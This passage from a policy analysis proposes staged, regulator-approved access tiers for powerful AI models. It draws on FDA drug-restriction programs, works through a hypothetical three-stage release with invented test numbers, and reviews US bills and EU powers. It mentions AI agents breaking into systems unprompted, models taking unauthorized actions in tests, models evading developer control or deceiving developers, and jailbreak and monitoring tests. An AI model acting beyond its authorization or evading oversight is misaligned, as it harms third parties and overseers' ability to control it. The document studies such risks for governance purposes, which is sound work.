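2. The manufacturer proposes a program and the FDA approves it. The program may require doctors to get certified, pharmacies to check a test result before dispensing, or patients to enroll in a registry.
3. The manufacturer runs the program and reports to the FDA on how well it works, at least after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year.
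4. The FDA keeps, changes or ends the restrictions. By law, they may not place an undue burden on patients' access to the drug.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in about one patient in a hundred it destroys most of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and some of these patients die of infections. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required regular blood tests, and pharmacies needed a recent result before they could dispense the drug. Manufacturers kept separate patient registries until 2015, when the FDA replaced them with one program that also certified doctors and pharmacies.

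The program made sure patients had their blood tested, but it also kept some from getting the drug. A new version of the registry worked so badly at its launch in November 2021 that the FDA let pharmacies dispense clozapine without the registry's authorization. Three years later, the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirements were unnecessary for safe use. The FDA told doctors and pharmacies in February 2025 that it no longer expected them to take part, and it formally ended the program that June. The drug was as dangerous as before, and its label still recommends blood tests, but the FDA had concluded that doctors could manage the danger without the program and that ending it would help more patients get treatment.

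An authority can therefore lift a restriction based on evidence, after advisers who do not sell the product discuss it publicly. But clozapine was restricted in some form for 36 years. Anthropic replaced its top model several times in 2026 alone, so a regime for AI would have to make such decisions in weeks.

The FDA also had an easier problem, because a blood test can detect the harm early and the patient has accepted the risk. No test can show that an approved user of an AI model is planning an attack, and the victims would not have accepted the risk.

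### What tiers would have to supply

A government that wanted to approve models in stages would need seven things from access tiers. Present programs supply few of them:

| Requirement | Restricted drugs | AI programs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of each tier | The FDA's approval states who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug | Companies define tiers in their own terms and can change them |
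| Common vetting standard | One set of rules for each restricted drug | Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own |
| Audited monitoring data | Manufacturers report to the FDA, which can inspect them | No published misuse figures or audits |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Benefits must outweigh risks, but the law sets no numerical test | Some thresholds for restricting a model, no pass mark for opening it |
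| Independent decision-maker | The FDA | The developer, sometimes under government pressure |
| Appeal | Manufacturers can dispute decisions within the FDA and in court | Applicants can reapply to the same company |
| A way to reverse a step | The FDA can tighten restrictions or withdraw approval | Developers can cut off hosted models within hours |

A legal definition has to cover more than a tier's name, because the developer can change what the tier includes. Anthropic split one level of access into three in October 2026, and it could change Defense Access at any time. An approval would have to state who may use the model, for what work, and whether they can prompt it or only receive results. For example, it might let verified security staff confirm flaws in systems their employer owns but not build exploits.

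Without a common vetting standard, regulators can infer little about one company's users from evidence about another's. But an attacker who learned to satisfy a shared standard could get into every program. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting only a minimum standard and letting developers add secret checks.

Auditors also need evidence to review, so customers who investigate their own alerts under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would have to report the results or give the auditor access to their storage.

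A government agency would be more independent than the developer, but not completely, because the government was using Mythos Preview when officials objected to adding new customers in April. The FDA does not compete with patients for the drugs it regulates, and an AI regulator would need to be similarly separate from the agencies that want the models for their own work.

Current access programs are strongest at reversing a release. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users within a day, whereas a drug recall has to reach every pharmacy. Nobody can recall published weights, so a staged regime would have to treat publishing them as a final step.

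### One model in three stages

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them far better than any public model. A regulator could release it in three stages. The numbers below are invented:

| | Stage 1: selected defenders | Stage 2: vetted professionals | Stage 3: the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 organizations with 3,000 named users | Up to 100,000 users who meet the common standard | Everyone, with exploit writing blocked except for vetted users |
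| Evidence required | The regulator's own tests of the model without safeguards, then 100 mock attacks from approved accounts | 300 false applications, and 2,000 hours of outside attempts to jailbreak the planned public version | Reports of jailbreaks, false blocks and attacks |
| Test for moving on | Monitoring catches at least 80 mock attacks, and members have fixed three-quarters of the serious flaws they found over 90 days ago | Vetting admits at most 3 false applicants, and no tester gets an exploit that existing public models cannot write | The block on exploit writing ends when equally capable models are freely available |
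| Trigger for moving back | Someone off the list uses the model for more than a day, or the model attacks a system outside its task | An approved user carries out an attack that monitoring misses for a week | A repeatable jailbreak yields exploits that other public models cannot write |

In the first round, the developer's monitoring catches 62 of the 100 mock attacks. The regulator keeps the model at stage 1 while the developer improves its monitoring. In a second round with new attacks, the monitoring catches 86, which puts the true detection rate for attacks of this kind between about 78% and 92%. By then, members have also fixed enough flaws, so the regulator opens stage 2.

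The regulator has to limit how often a developer can retake such a test. If monitoring really catches only 70% of mock attacks, the chance that it catches at least 80 in one round is just under 2%, but the chance that it does so at least once in ten rounds is about 15%. Members could also meet the patching criterion by recording only the flaws they expect to fix, so the regulator would need to see every flaw that the model reported.

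At stage 2, vetting admits three of the 300 false applicants, which is a pass. The regulator can then be 95% confident that vetting admits fewer than about 2.6% of such applicants. The jailbreak test is feasible, since a team of ten could do the 2,000 hours of work in five weeks.

One tester then gets the planned public version to write a working exploit. The regulator tries the same request on other public models, and two of them also write the exploit, so it does not count against the model. Under the same rule, the Commerce Department would have had no reason to restrict Fable 5 in June over the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, because other models could produce it too.

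Four months after the public release, a researcher finds a jailbreak that does give new capabilities. The regulator reverses only the affected part of the approval. The developer sends all cybersecurity requests from the public to a weaker model until it fixes the vulnerability. Vetted users can keep working, which they could not do in June.

The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April lasted about two weeks, so it would have triggered a move back from stage 1. No further members could have joined until Anthropic had shown the regulator that it had closed the contractors' route. Anthropic closed that route the day it learned of it, so the delay could have been short.

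### Models that act on their own

Vetting users does not stop a model from attacking systems unprompted. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which would pass any identity check, led to unauthorized actions by two models.

A small first stage still helps somewhat by limiting how many copies of the model are running and for whom. The regulator can also require members to use the model on networks from which it cannot reach third parties' systems. But the developer's own staff use a model before any customer does, so a regime meant to contain the model as well as its users would need an earlier stage for internal use, with its own tests and criteria for stopping.

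Several proposals in Congress would cover developers' internal use of models or models that are out of control. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would regulate the largest developers. As introduced, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that made it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover containment as well, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a separate bill that would require a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down.

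### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

A regulator may hesitate to take a model away from hospitals and power companies that have built their defenses around it. If everyone expects that hesitation, the triggers for moving back to an earlier stage become less credible. Drug regulators face the same problem. Patients who stop clozapine suddenly can relapse badly, which is one reason the FDA let pharmacies bypass the failing registry instead of making patients wait for repairs.

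Partial restrictions are easier to use than full withdrawal. A regulator can stop new admissions, disable exploit writing while leaving malware analysis available, or let members receive the model's results without prompting it. It can also require members to keep a second model ready, as banks keep backup systems. These measures make withdrawal less harmful, but they cannot help much if the model that has become dangerous is the only adequate one.

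The law would also have to permit small steps. Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk. The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

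Anthropic had good reason to want a high bar, because in June it lost two products to an order whose evidence the government never published. But a staged regime could not work if the government's only power were an emergency shutdown that had to meet that bar. If a monitoring system catches only 62 of 100 mock attacks, that is a reason not to admit more users, even though nobody could show that it will lead to 50 imminent deaths. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. One solution is to keep the high bar for emergency shutdowns and set a lower one for refusing to expand access, since a refusal takes nothing away from existing users.

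### Who checks the developer's evidence

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. In a staged approval regime, a finding like this would help determine which groups could get access to the model.

Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Anthropic was probably right, but they considered the evidence too shallow for stronger models. Much of it came from experts, possibly fewer than ten, who judged the quality of the model's ideas and advice. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had added no new automated test for this threshold since late May 2026.

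The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours to analyze and design RNA sequences. The model had a specialized processor, up to two hours of tool use, and up to one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At Fable 5.1's price, a million tokens cost $50, while the reviewers valued a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so a low score may partly reflect the limit. Anthropic could settle this by repeating the test with several budgets and publishing the scores.

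Anthropic had given outside groups a nearly final version to examine for other dangers, such as a model acting on its own, but it disclosed no such check of chemical and biological risks. An outside assessor could read the unpublished results, question Anthropic's staff and state publicly whether it agreed, without having to repeat dangerous experiments.

Several proposals would make outside checks compulsory, but they differ on who does the checking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the largest developers. An organization would lose its license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would discourage assessors from being lenient to please developers.

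It is harder to keep payment from biasing evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule prevents an outright bribe, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a motive to be lenient. The July FRONTIER Act would require verification organizations to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the auditors' independence, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

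A regulator could do the testing itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) favored placing independent monitors inside AI companies, where they would see failed tests and internal disagreements that a company might leave out of a report. But monitors who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, and a government may struggle to hire enough qualified people.

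Drug regulation shows the risk of relying on manufacturers' reports about themselves. In 2013, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed manufacturers' assessments of 49 drug safety programs. Nearly half of the assessments lacked some of the information that the FDA had requested. A legal duty to report therefore works only if the regulator has the staff and the will to reject incomplete reports.

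A more basic problem is that regulators and auditors still lack agreed methods for evaluating AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a June draft of federal AI legislation for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist, and predicted that building them would take several years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the same complaint about the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has nevertheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Because there is no licensing system, those auditors will have no official standard to meet.

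### When a temporary tier becomes a permanent privilege

Some companies can profit from a restriction that began as a safety measure, and so defend it. A security company with early access to the best model can offer services that its competitors cannot, and it gains nothing from a wider release. The developer can charge more for the model while access is scarce. If these companies also advise the regulator on whether the wider public is ready, they have an incentive to keep finding risks that justify delay.

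This has happened with medicines. Companies that want to sell a generic drug must first compare it with the original, so they need samples of it. Some makers of original drugs refused to sell samples, citing the safety restrictions on distribution. In 2019, Congress passed a law that lets generic companies sue for them.

It would help if each restriction expired after a set period, such as six months, unless the regulator published evidence for renewing it. Those who want to keep the restriction would then have to make the case for it. However, an understaffed agency could miss a deadline and let a dangerous capability become public. To avoid this, the model could open to the next group of vetted users, rather than to everyone, when a restriction expires.

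A tier can be permanent without being a privilege, as long as newcomers can get in. The rules on who may handle Ebola virus have no end date, and few people think they should. AI capabilities in advanced biology may need lasting restrictions for the same reason, since biologists have no finite list of flaws to fix. A tier that admits everyone who meets a published standard can last for decades without protecting anyone from competition. If a developer or a cabinet secretary chooses the companies instead, the tier distorts the market immediately.

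### What US law and the bills in Congress would permit

No US statute creates a staged approval regime for AI models. The sequence in the June executive order is voluntary. The Commerce Department's one compulsory intervention relied on export controls, which the office of Rep. Ted Lieu called an awkward way to shut down AI systems.

Congress has considered compulsory testing for some time. In the autumn of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the most powerful models go through a Department of Energy testing program before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By early December 2026, three newer proposals had overtaken that one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

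| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
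| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They would supply several things that present programs lack, most importantly a decision-maker outside the company. But Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on vetted users in any of them. A staged regime also has to decide who may use a model, and the proposals mainly concern whether a developer may release it.

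The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to a staged regime because it requires a license. If the law allows conditions, a regulator that can refuse a license could also grant one for a limited group. It could then approve Mythos for verified security teams and review it separately before public release. If the law allowed only full approval or refusal, the regulator would have to either keep a useful model from defenders or allow its release to everyone.

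The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before internal use as well as before release, so it could supply the earlier stage that uncontrolled models require. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. Rep. Sara Jacobs described "civil penalties for violations and targeted emergency authority" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants six months after Glasswing began, so it could repeat that process three times in those 18 months.

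The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how ordinary legal definitions would treat access tiers. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless that use is mainly for development or evaluation. Project Glasswing would have counted as deployment on its first day, because members used Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Giving the model to government testers would not have counted. The definition does not distinguish a release to 50 organizations from a release to 50 million people.

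The bill's term "substantial modification" could also draw that line. It means a significant change in a model's deployment that requires a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are a new feature, a new way to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights. Opening a model to a much larger group would fit the definition, though it is not among the examples. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the detailed criteria and could include such expansions in them. The developer would then have to disclose the change but would not need permission to make it.

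The July text also defines adequate safety much as drug law does. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The same model could pass this test for hospital security teams and fail it for anonymous users, because its benefits and risks depend on who uses it. The bill applies the test to the model as a whole, so it would need a small change to allow separate decisions for each tier.

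The bill's incident reports would miss some of the failures that matter most for tiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. None of these three clearly covers a criminal who passes vetting or uses a stolen account. The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified, because the group used the model without reaching its weights. A regulator deciding whether to open the next stage would want to know about such cases.

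A staged approval regime would also need penalties strong enough to deter large developers. The June draft that preceded the bill set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill reserves its outside assessments for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. A company that size could easily earn more than the fine by opening a tier too early. Losing permission to run the tier would be a stronger deterrent.

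None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, where it has been since July. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

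### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had binding powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also make the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

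The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the level the law associates with systemic risk, but it does not require the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can move a model back a stage, but it does not decide when the model may move forward.

One provision could nevertheless give access tiers legal force. Before it demands a measure, the Commission can hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company could, for instance, promise to offer exploit writing only to users who pass a defined check, and to ask the Commission before lowering that standard. The tier would then have a legal definition, an outside enforcer and a penalty for violations. But this route depends on the developer making an offer, and the model may have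 been on sale for months by the time the Commission identifies a risk and opens talks.
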